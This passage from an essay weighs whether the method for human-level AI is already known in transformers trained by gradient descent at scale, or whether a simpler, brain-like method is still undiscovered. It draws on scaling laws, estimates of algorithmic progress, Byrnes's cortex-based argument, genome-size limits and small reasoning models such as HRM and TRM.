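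The leading design for language was still the LSTM (long short-term memory) of 1997, which processes one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, replaced it with the transformer. At each position, a transformer scores how relevant every earlier token is and takes a mixture weighted by those scores, instead of relying on a running summary. In "the keys that she left in the car are", a transformer predicting "are" can draw directly on "keys". During training it can also process all positions in a passage at once, which keeps the thousands of small processors on a graphics chip busy. The larger version in the 2017 paper took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train.

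In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of such models falls regularly as they grow. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered it by about 11%, across many orders of magnitude. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is some 600,000 times as much as AlexNet used and would have taken the 1980s workstation ten billion years.

A later version of the scaling law, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), separates the size of the network from the amount of text:

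L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to experiments. A bigger network shrinks only the second term, so adding parameters without adding text soon gains very little. Kaplan's group had recommended training networks that were too big on too little text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, while its Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so both used between 5 and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Chinchilla was clearly better.

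This regularity separates gradient descent from the general methods that failed. A computer ten times as fast let the General Problem Solver look about one step further ahead, whereas a language model improves by a steady, predictable amount with ten times the compute, and so far these improvements have kept adding up.

### Forecasts from hardware

In *Power and Presence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued that growth in computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive. He estimated the power needed from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs used about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. The best supercomputers of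 1998 reached a few per cent of that. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s.

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. A graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600 does about 8 × 10¹³ floating-point operations per second, though these are not quite the same as instructions. His estimate for the brain is much less certain, because nobody knows whether the rest of the brain works like the retina. It also covers only the computation needed to run a mind, not to train one. Twenty years of learning at 10¹⁴ operations per second comes to about 6 × 10²² operations. Training GPT-3 took five times as many, and the result fell far short of human-level AI. Either Moravec's estimate was too low or gradient descent on text is a much less efficient way to learn than the brain's.

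In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (the study of learning by trial and error), argues that general methods that exploit computation have beaten all others by a large margin over seventy years of AI. He says researchers keep working as though the available computing power were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge the main way to improve a program. This helps for a while, but computing power grows enormously within slightly more than the length of a research project, and the hand-built knowledge makes that power harder to exploit. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

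Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. He thinks they should build in only the methods that can find this complexity by themselves. He and Lenat agree that a mind contains a vast amount of detail, but they disagree about whether people have to put it there.

The rule is less reliable than the essay suggests. Resolution was also a general method, but it still fell short on faster computers. The rule works for methods whose results improve at a decent rate as compute grows, and before 2012 it was not obvious that neural networks were among them.

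### Two hundred lines of Python

Karpathy's *microgpt*, a post from February 2026, shows how short the method is. It presents a single file of 200 lines of Python code that trains a small language model and then generates text with it, without using outside libraries. The file contains a dataset, a tokenizer, backpropagation, a transformer much like GPT-2, Adam (a refined version of gradient descent), and the loops for training and generating text. Karpathy says he can't simplify it any further and that "everything else is just efficiency".

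The model has 4,192 parameters and learns to generate plausible-looking names for people, one letter at a time, in about a minute on a laptop. Its loss starts near 3.3, which is equivalent to guessing at random among 27 symbols (the alphabet and an end marker), and falls to about 2.4, which is equivalent to guessing among 11. GPT-3 had about 40 million times as many parameters.

A frontier system needs a lot that is not in the file. Some of it improves efficiency by splitting the work across tens of thousands of chips, keeping them busy, and storing numbers in fewer bits. Without these steps, a company could in principle get the same model, but it would take much longer.

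Preparing the training data, however, is complicated. Developers collect trillions of tokens, filter out low-quality text, and choose the proportions of code, mathematics and ordinary prose. They also use existing models and pay human experts to produce more data.

Post-training then turns a predictor of text into a model that follows instructions. Developers first continue the training on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the tokens in the successful ones more probable. This is how "reasoning" models learned to work through a problem at length before answering. Post-training does more than improve efficiency, because it adds abilities that predicting web pages alone would not reliably produce. But each procedure is also short, and all of them adjust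 the same network by gradient descent. Including them would add a few pages to the recipe, not counting the expert examples and practice tasks.

### What the systems can do in late 2026

Individual AI tests quickly stop being useful, because models soon score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumed that the expected score follows an S-shaped curve in C − D, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. They then found the values that best fit the 1,324 known scores, which allows comparisons between models that were never given the same test. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which the researchers admit is false but find useful.

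The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures every other model against them. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists that model at 167. The 17-point gain in the thirteen months after GPT-5 was nearly as large as the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

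METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. GPT-4's was about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale predicts time horizons well. Extending the trend, they projected a time horizon of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

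In December 2025 the same researchers ranked FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, among the most difficult tests. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, QbitAI reported, and Epoch AI declared the test exhausted. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. In September the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% in its standard set-up and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The 37-point difference came from software around the model, not from further training.

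As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, all of these systems are transformers trained by gradient descent, first on text and then with reinforcement learning. That is the strongest evidence that the method is already known. It isn't conclusive, because doing well on tests doesn't show that a system can do a job, and the faults Demis Hassabis listed in April included an inability to keep learning from experience. More compute and data may remove such faults, but if removing them takes a new idea, the known method was only part of the answer.

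### Ideas or computing power

Even if the 1986 method is the core of today's systems, it might owe its success to hundreds of later inventions. To find out, researchers measure how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance and how fast that amount falls as methods improve.

Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 by comparing how well about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 predict standard collections of text. They added time to the scaling law above, so that a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying the parameters and the data by fixed factors, which they estimated from the models' scores. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a drop of roughly 3× a year and 22,000× between 2014 and 2023. Over the same period, the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold. They estimated that compute accounted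 for 60–95% of the improvement and better methods for the rest.

A factor of 22,000 is still large, and if it came from thousands of separate discoveries, the method would no longer be simple, which would undermine the case. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace its sources by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers, removed one modern component at a time, such as a newer way of encoding word order, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2, and all of them together reduced it by a factor of less than 10.

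They then compared transformers with LSTMs at several sizes and found that the gap grows with size. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the gap reaches 352×. The Chinchilla correction, which better balances parameters and training text, multiplies this by 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total.

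This helps explain why the 2024 study, which gave the transformer the same advantage at every size, had put that advantage at only about 7×. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who expects a different paradigm to replace language models, describes a case in which developers adopt the transformer once and then change nothing for seven years except to add compute. The transformer's lead over the LSTM would keep growing, and the 2024 method would count this growth as seven years of better algorithms. Ho and colleagues had warned that the value of an idea may depend on scale, and noted that their data contained no directly observed gain close to 22,000×.

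Gundlach's group extrapolated across five orders of magnitude in compute from experiments whose largest transformers had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this leap heroic. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the 352× figure considerably, and years of tuning large LSTMs might narrow the gap. The finding that most small changes are worth little is much more reliable than the exact size of the transformer's lead.

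Other estimates are far higher. In December 2025 Ho's group made a new estimate using their combined scale of 38 tests in place of text prediction, and their main figure was 6× a year. In the same month Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the training compute needed to match a result falls once somebody has achieved it. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by 16× a year on the median line and by almost 60× on a weighted average. Scher's own guess for the following year was 20×, with an 80% range from 2× to 200×.

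The individual lines ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. A critic in the comments took this as a sign that the method was unreliable, and also suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high result. Scher removed both and got 16× and 44×. The critic then withdrew the objection about the two models, but not the one about reliability.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. A latecomer can train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance for 3% of the training compute. Scher's figures count only the small model's compute, so they show how fast followers catch up but little about what it takes to reach a given level of performance first. The benchmark studies also include some post-training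 and the effect of better data, both of which the study of text prediction mostly leaves out.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 on one test of knowledge and reasoning. Methods shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. Meanwhile, the compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold, and that growth alone can account for the whole improvement at the top. Among small models, better methods mattered more than added compute. The compute a major developer needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, mostly because of shared progress and the companies' own techniques.

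| Study | What it compares | Fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1× a year |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | prediction of standard texts | 3× a year |
| Mertens and colleagues | one benchmark, methods the field shares | 7.5× in under two years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6× a year |
| MIRI | cheapest model to repeat a given score | 16× to 60× a year |

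One of the researchers behind the 2024 study now guesses about 10× a year in the Epoch AI post, but would not be surprised by anything from 2× to 50×. The post points out that such rates are strange. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two are not very different as algorithms. Growing returns to the transformer may explain part of this. Better data probably explains a good deal of the rest, especially since models have recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute.

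OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Karpathy's program nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction. Byrnes guesses that 6× came from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better training text. He calls himself no expert and was only trying to find factors that multiply to 600, but his estimate agrees with the experiments in giving learning algorithms a modest role.

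If Gundlach's group is roughly right, the known method is still short, consisting of backpropagation, the transformer, a sensible ratio of network size to training text, and many minor improvements. Computing budgets grew about 4.1× a year in their data, so a gain of 3,360× equals less than six years of growth. An LSTM would need somewhat longer than that to catch a 2023 transformer, because the gap widens with size. On these figures, never finding the transformer would have delayed progress by several years rather than decades.

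Their result also suggests why nobody found the transformer sooner. At the scale of the 1990s it would have had little or no advantage, so a researcher who tried it would probably have dropped it. The same goes for some later ideas. Epoch AI, for example, thinks training GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time. Researchers therefore needed computing power to tell which ideas were good as well as to run them. By the same logic, there may be other methods that look poor at every scale anyone has tried but would win at a larger one.

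### Data and data centres

A defender of Lenat could say this proves him half right. The knowledge in a language model comes from people who wrote it down, and the 200 lines of *microgpt* are useless without their writing. Companies also keep adding knowledge by hand. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which sells training data, had over $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and practice environments for reinforcement learning. That is far more than anyone spent on Cyc.

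But this reliance on people differs from the hand-coding that Lenat thought necessary. People wrote most of the training text without a machine in mind. Even paid experts mostly write examples or grade answers, and gradient descent finds what the examples have in common. In some subjects the method needs no human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules of chess and Go, played against itself and became stronger than any human player. This worked because the rules determine who has won. Few office jobs have a rule like that, so the method will probably depend on people for longer there.

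The objection does limit the claim. A method can count as simple here however much data it uses, so the known method would not satisfy someone who wants the whole recipe, including the data, to be short.

It is also hard to call a method a shortcut when it needs a data centre. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs is growing about 5× a year and datasets 2.5× a year. By the strict definition, this method is not a shortcut, because it is the route researchers are already following and a shortcut has to be far cheaper or quicker than that route.

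People who hold this position can accept that, because they claim that the simple method is known, and a simple method can still need a lot of computing power. The price of reaching a given level of ability also falls over time, as the $73 copy of GPT-2 shows, though each new level has so far needed a larger machine than the last. But they can't show that no more efficient method exists. A human brain learns on about 20 watts and from far less text than a language model, so the need for so much power and text may come from gradient descent rather than from intelligence itself.

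## The case that a simple method is still undiscovered

The human brain is an existence proof for human-level intelligence, meaning a working example that shows it is possible. People who think a simple method is still undiscovered point to how few resources the brain needs as evidence that a much more efficient way of learning exists. They also have to show that this way of learning is simple and that AI companies aren't already using something much like it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has made the most detailed recent case for this view.

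### Byrnes's argument

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) proposes testing whether language models can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. Groups of people do this, but hardly anyone could do it alone, so the test demands more than matching one person. Byrnes says language models need someone to keep assigning the next task, and he expects that to be true of later versions too. Some algorithm must be able to do it, because brains do, so he concludes that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. He says they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which developers make up for with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

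Byrnes locates this core in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which handles vision, language, movement and planning. He describes it as one more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts with random settings. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, most with about six layers of cells. Dozens of theories explain what the layers do, and they contradict each other. Byrnes points out that anyone with a complete and correct theory could turn it into a program that sees, talks and runs companies, whereas the existing simulations are toys.

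One brain design also works for a huge range of jobs. A person who tries to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within hours, without anyone doing new research first. Byrnes expects a future AI to learn new work the same way, so companies would no longer need to do separate engineering for each application.

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be about enough to run a human-level system, and even to train it from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, which he puts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The resulting 2 × 10²² FLOP is about a third of what Moravec's estimate of the brain implies for twenty years of learning. A card that does 8 × 10¹³ operations a second would need eight years to train the system. Less precise arithmetic, which such cards do several times faster, might cut that to a year or two. Byrnes allows many months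 for a single card and thinks researchers would use something like ten data-centre chips instead. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those would need 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he expects. His numbers are roughly consistent, but they depend on his view of what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the post.

If Byrnes is right, the method would be a shortcut in the strict sense, and it would arrive suddenly. He guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of work would separate its first impressive results from superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. The scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the difference because language models gain ability quickly by imitating text, then slow down near the limit of what people know. A brain-like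 system would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did, and would look useless for most of its development. By the time it could do valuable intellectual work, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems, and they could easily make it larger and faster and run many copies.

A commenter on the post objects that early versions of a new method are usually inefficient and need big machines. The commenter expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter adds that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick development, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years to develop. Even AlphaZero is a doubtful example to the commenter, who estimates that it takes 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human level at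 Go to a strongly superhuman one.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm of language models since the transformer add up to less than a factor of ten, apart from the Chinchilla correction. He bases this largely on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and takes it as weak evidence that researchers who have a new method soon get close to its limits. Part of the evidence counts against his view, because the transformer's advantage grew with scale, and a researcher with one gaming graphics card might overlook a similar method.

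Byrnes thinks the new paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away and stresses that nobody knows. He grants that inventions this valuable rarely go unnoticed for long, but thinks a few have.

### The size of the genome

Byrnes also argues that even if the cortex isn't uniform, the instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome, which is small. Nielsen's LibreTexts chapter gives figures for this limit.

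1. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of some 3 billion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code.
2. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits, and the difference comes to 250 million bits.
3. Nobody knows how much of this concerns the brain. Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits.
4. English text contains about one bit of information per letter, because so much of it is predictable. So 125 million bits correspond to about 25 million words, or thirty King James Bibles.
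5. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Describing each one with ten numbers takes around 70 quadrillion bits.

Describing the wiring therefore takes about half a billion times as many bits as describing the genetic difference. The genome cannot contain a list of the brain's connections, so it can only specify a general plan, and growth and learning have to determine the individual connections.

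The inputs to this comparison have two weaknesses, but the margin is so large that they hardly matter. Even the whole human genome, at about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, is more than ten million times smaller than the description of the wiring. The first weakness is that starting from the chimpanzee leaves out everything the two species share, and Nielsen admits that the key to intelligence might lie in the shared part. The second is that the count of differing letters is out of date. When DongAhn Yoo and colleagues published complete ape genomes in 2025, they found that at least an eighth of an ape's genome doesn't line up one-to-one with another's.

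A simple method should fit on a few pages, but 25 million words would fill about 50,000 pages. That is easily enough room to describe Minsky's whole society of special-purpose agents. The calculation rules out a brain that depends on trillions of separately specified details, but the plan could still contain one principle or ten thousand.

A genome also does nothing by itself. A fertilized egg already contains thousands of kinds of working protein, and chemistry folds new ones into shape without any extra DNA. A programmer copying this process would have to write all of that out. This is a fair objection to treating the genome as a complete program, but the rest of the egg probably contains little information specific to thinking. Karpathy's 200 lines of Python also depend on an interpreter with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, but that interpreter can run payroll software equally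 well. A mouse's egg has much the same machinery as a human one, so most of the inherited difference between their minds has to come from the DNA.

### One circuit, many jobs

Byrnes can get from 50,000 pages to a few only if the cortex is uniform. That idea comes from Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins. In 1957 he reported that cells stacked above one another in a cat's cortex respond to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. In a 1978 essay he proposed that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit and that regions differ mainly in what they connect to. On this view, the visual cortex processes vision because it receives input from the eyes.

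Byrnes told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, that he came across the theory around 2019 through Jeff Hawkins, an engineer turned brain theorist. Hawkins claimed to be well on his way to working out the algorithm and using it to build AGI. Byrnes accepted the uniformity but doubted Hawkins's other claims. Hawkins had already emphasized the idea in a 2004 book, so two decades of work on it have not produced the algorithm.

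The rewired ferrets of Mriganka Sur's group are the best-known test. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur checked what such animals experienced, as far as anyone can. They rewired only one half of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. During training, they showed the lights only to the normal half. When a light later appeared where only the rewired half could see it, the ferrets mostly chose the spout for lights. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals no longer responded to lights there. So the auditory cortex was processing signals from the eyes, and the ferrets treated the result as sight.

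Their vision was blurry, though, and the experiment only swapped one sense for another. Research on blind people goes further. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex of people blind from an early age, and those people made more mistakes reading Braille. Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2011 that the visual cortex also responds to spoken sentences in people born blind. Cortex that normally processes images can apparently take part in language, which is quite strong evidence for a flexible learning method.

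But the regions of the cortex differ. Nerve cells are several times denser in a monkey's primary visual cortex than in some other regions, and the motor cortex lacks a clear fourth layer. Byrnes told Shapira that the number of layers varies and that he doesn't see this as a problem. Counting layers can't settle whether the regions use the same learning algorithm, because two neural networks of different widths can use the same one, and two circuits that look alike could compute different things.

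The cortex is also only part of the brain. In Byrnes's picture, innate drives supply the goals, such as avoiding pain, eating when hungry and caring what other people think, and the cortex learns how to satisfy them. His research programme is to work out the social drives, which suggests that they are not simple. An engineer might not need all of the innate drives, since AlphaZero's only goal was to win, but a system that has to run a company needs some way of telling whether things are going well.

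Rats are another problem for the theory, because their cortex has the same layered structure as the human cortex but they can't do algebra. If this difference in ability comes mostly from size, the brain's method also depends on scale, and a small version of it may look unimpressive.

The cortex might even be doing roughly what trained networks already do. The first layer of AlexNet learned to detect edges at different angles without being told to look for them, much as the ferrets' auditory cortex did. So the ferret results support the idea of a general learning method, but that method could be related to gradient descent. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the internal activity of some language models predicted people's brain responses to sentences almost as well as the noise in the recordings allowed. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues later found that simpler features, such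 as a sentence's length and position, explained much of the match.

But it is hard to see how a brain could run backpropagation, because the backward pass needs the same connection strengths as the forward pass, and nerve fibres mostly carry signals one way. Some researchers think the brain approximates backpropagation anyway. If they are right, the cortex would be an existence proof for the second position rather than the third.

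### What evolution's success shows

A more general argument says that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, intelligent engineers should manage it too. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in this. Suppose evolution produces intelligent life on only one suitable planet in a trillion trillion. Everyone who asks whether it succeeded on their own planet will still find that it did. People would make the same observation if intelligence were easy to evolve, so the observation alone doesn't favour either possibility. (Some philosophers reason differently and think that existing at all is evidence for a universe with many observers. That would favour the easy case.)

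Other animals provide evidence here because people could ask this question even if octopuses had never become intelligent. Octopuses solve puzzles, and their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. Crows also evolved much of their intelligence separately. Shulman and Bostrom take such cases as evidence that much of the path to human intelligence isn't extremely improbable. This evidence doesn't cover the steps from a crow's abilities to a person's, or the first nerve cells, which evolved before these lineages split.

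This weakens the hope that someone will find the method soon, but it doesn't affect the genome calculation. People could only have found themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, but the genome that produces intelligence didn't have to fit into 750 megabytes.

### Whether people really learn from less

A 12-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while a frontier language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, imitated about 18 years of human play and then practised against itself for 13,300 years. A person can become competitive in under a year. This gap in how much experience people and machines need is many people's main reason for expecting a method that needs few resources, though Byrnes says it isn't his.

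*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post from June 2026, argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. Like LeCun's critics, it counts a teenager's earlier years as part of learning to drive. The post relies on an experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018), who removed the clues people use from a simple platform game. For example, they replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks and disguised which surfaces a player could stand on. Players finished the original game in less than two minutes, but took more than 20 when the main clues about objects were hidden. Most of the changes barely affected a learning program that played a smaller version, because it had never used those clues.

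The post predicts real improvements on known algorithms, but also that most of them would need more compute than frontier systems use now, whereas Byrnes expects them to need less.

Byrnes replied in the comments that people keep a large advantage in a fair comparison. He argued that nobody can give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, then thirty hours behind the wheel, and get a competent driver. The post's author estimated a roughly 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program would learn, from about two years of varied driving, to drive as well as a person. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of a Tesla's computer. Nobody has tried this, so both the 60% estimate and Byrnes's confidence that it would fail are guesses.

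He also answered the claim that children take in huge amounts of data through their senses. By his recollection, more than 99% of it is visual, yet people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else. This is a strong reply about sensory data, but it doesn't address the expectations that people inherit. Byrnes conceded that his opponents have a coherent view, in which the brain might be like an extremely large language model with 100 trillion parameters. He rejected it because brains learn continually, plan with a model of the world and have circuits unlike a transformer's layers.

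His July 2026 post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, argues that language models owe much more to imitating text than to reinforcement learning. He measures this by counting how many times each stage doubles the chance of solving a task. In a made-up example, imitation doubles the chance 322 times, to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then doubles it ten more times, to 90%. He stresses that those last ten doublings matter a great deal in practice. The comparison starts from random tokens, which would make almost any first stage look enormous.

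Byrnes therefore thinks language models do best where they can borrow human concepts. AlphaZero built its own understanding of chess and Go from scratch in days, and he sees no sign of language models doing that for a new subject. He says mathematicians can usually follow an AI's proof with ideas they already have, though he is mainly thinking of one result, on the unit distance conjecture in geometry. In the comments, he still held that language models can't do a certain kind of figuring out over long periods, "not now and not ever", but found it tricky to derive concrete predictions from that. Without clear predictions, his claim is hard to refute and isn't much help in deciding between the positions.

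### Who is looking, and for what

A new paradigm could replace more or less of what today's models are built on. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges the discoveries behind these models as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through deep learning around 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The post predicts that human-level AI would branch off after neural networks, because the brain is a neural network, and probably after deep learning as well. Most of the best-known people looking for a new paradigm also want to replace a fairly recent discovery.

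Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, AMI Labs, around one of his ideas. He thinks predicting every word or pixel wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, so his networks predict an abstract summary of what comes next. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) used this approach to learn from more than a million hours of video. After only 62 additional hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in a laboratory that wasn't in its training data. But V-JEPA 2 is still a transformer that learns by gradient descent, so LeCun has changed what the network predicts and kept most of the known method.

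Richard Sutton wants systems that never stop learning from their own experience. He objects that a language model has no goal in the world and gets no signal about whether its answers turned out to be right. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues found that ordinary networks can get worse at learning new tasks as they train on more of them. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a network with essentially no middle layers. Periodically resetting a few little-used units largely fixed the problem. The fix takes only a few lines of code, and researchers found it decades after backpropagation, so at least some simple and useful ideas were still undiscovered.

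John Carmack, the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*, is the most explicit that the method will be simple. He has said that the program for human-level AI will be tens of thousands of lines long and needs perhaps half a dozen key insights, each of which would fit on the back of an envelope. His company, Keen Technologies, has worked with Sutton since 2023. In 2025 Carmack showed a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a joystick. Unlike a simulated game, the console keeps running while the program computes its next move, and he reported that such delays cause trouble for standard learning programs.

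Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he said that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research, because today's models generalize dramatically worse than people do. He said he had ideas about what is missing but would not discuss them, so outsiders can't judge them.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He and Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea to combine neural networks with a search for short programs. The network suggests programs that might explain a few examples, and the search tests them. A blind search is hopeless because there are too many candidate programs. The network could cut that number enormously, but only if its suggestions are good.

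*Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, suggests training extremely large networks with a very high learning rate, which is the size of each step in gradient descent. The network would memorize little and do badly until near the end of training, when it would settle on a solution that generalizes well. If this worked, a researcher who stopped early because of the poor results would have missed it. The method also calls for a far bigger network than Byrnes could fit on a gaming card, so even people who look to the brain for a better method disagree about how much computing power it should need.

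None of these projects has publicly produced a general system that rivals a language model. Their proposals also differ a lot, which could mean either that one of them is right or that several separate things are missing.

Many researchers share the doubts about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a panel report in March 2025, and 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities, where few people can train large models, and the survey predates most of the gains made in the eighteen months after the report. The answers also don't show what respondents thought was missing. Someone could answer "unlikely" because they think AGI needs a breakthrough on the scale of Newton's, or because they think it needs fifty modest improvements.

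### Very small models

In 2025 two tiny networks seemed to show that most of a language model's size is unnecessary. Guan Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence built the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has only two layers. TRM keeps a draft answer and working notes. It updates the notes several times, then improves the draft, and repeats this process up to 16 times.

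Both worked on ARC-AGI, in which each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation retested them on puzzles it keeps hidden.

| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1, developers' figure | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-1, hidden puzzles | 32% | 40% |
| ARC-AGI-2, developers' figure | 5% | 8% |
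| ARC-AGI-2, hidden puzzles | 2% | about 6% |

GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many parameters as TRM. Both small models beat several much larger language models on these puzzles at the time, though the best language models have since come close to 100% on ARC-AGI-1.

The ARC Prize Foundation also tested which parts of HRM produced its score. The two-speed design contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five points of HRM. The repeated refinement mattered much more, and the first extra round alone added 13 points. The foundation then trained HRM only on the solved examples that come with the test puzzles, and it still scored 31%, compared with 41% after the full training.

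That last result shows how narrow the skill is. HRM trains on the solved examples from the puzzles it will be tested on, along with rotated and recoloured copies. Each puzzle gets its own label, and the network can't attempt a puzzle whose label it hasn't trained on. This is within the rules, since the answers stay hidden, but HRM mostly learns a few hundred particular puzzles and gains little general skill at solving new ones. TRM is trained the same way. Later in 2025, a group at MIT got about 55% on ARC-AGI-1 with a small transformer that treats the grids as pictures, so good results don't depend on the new designs.

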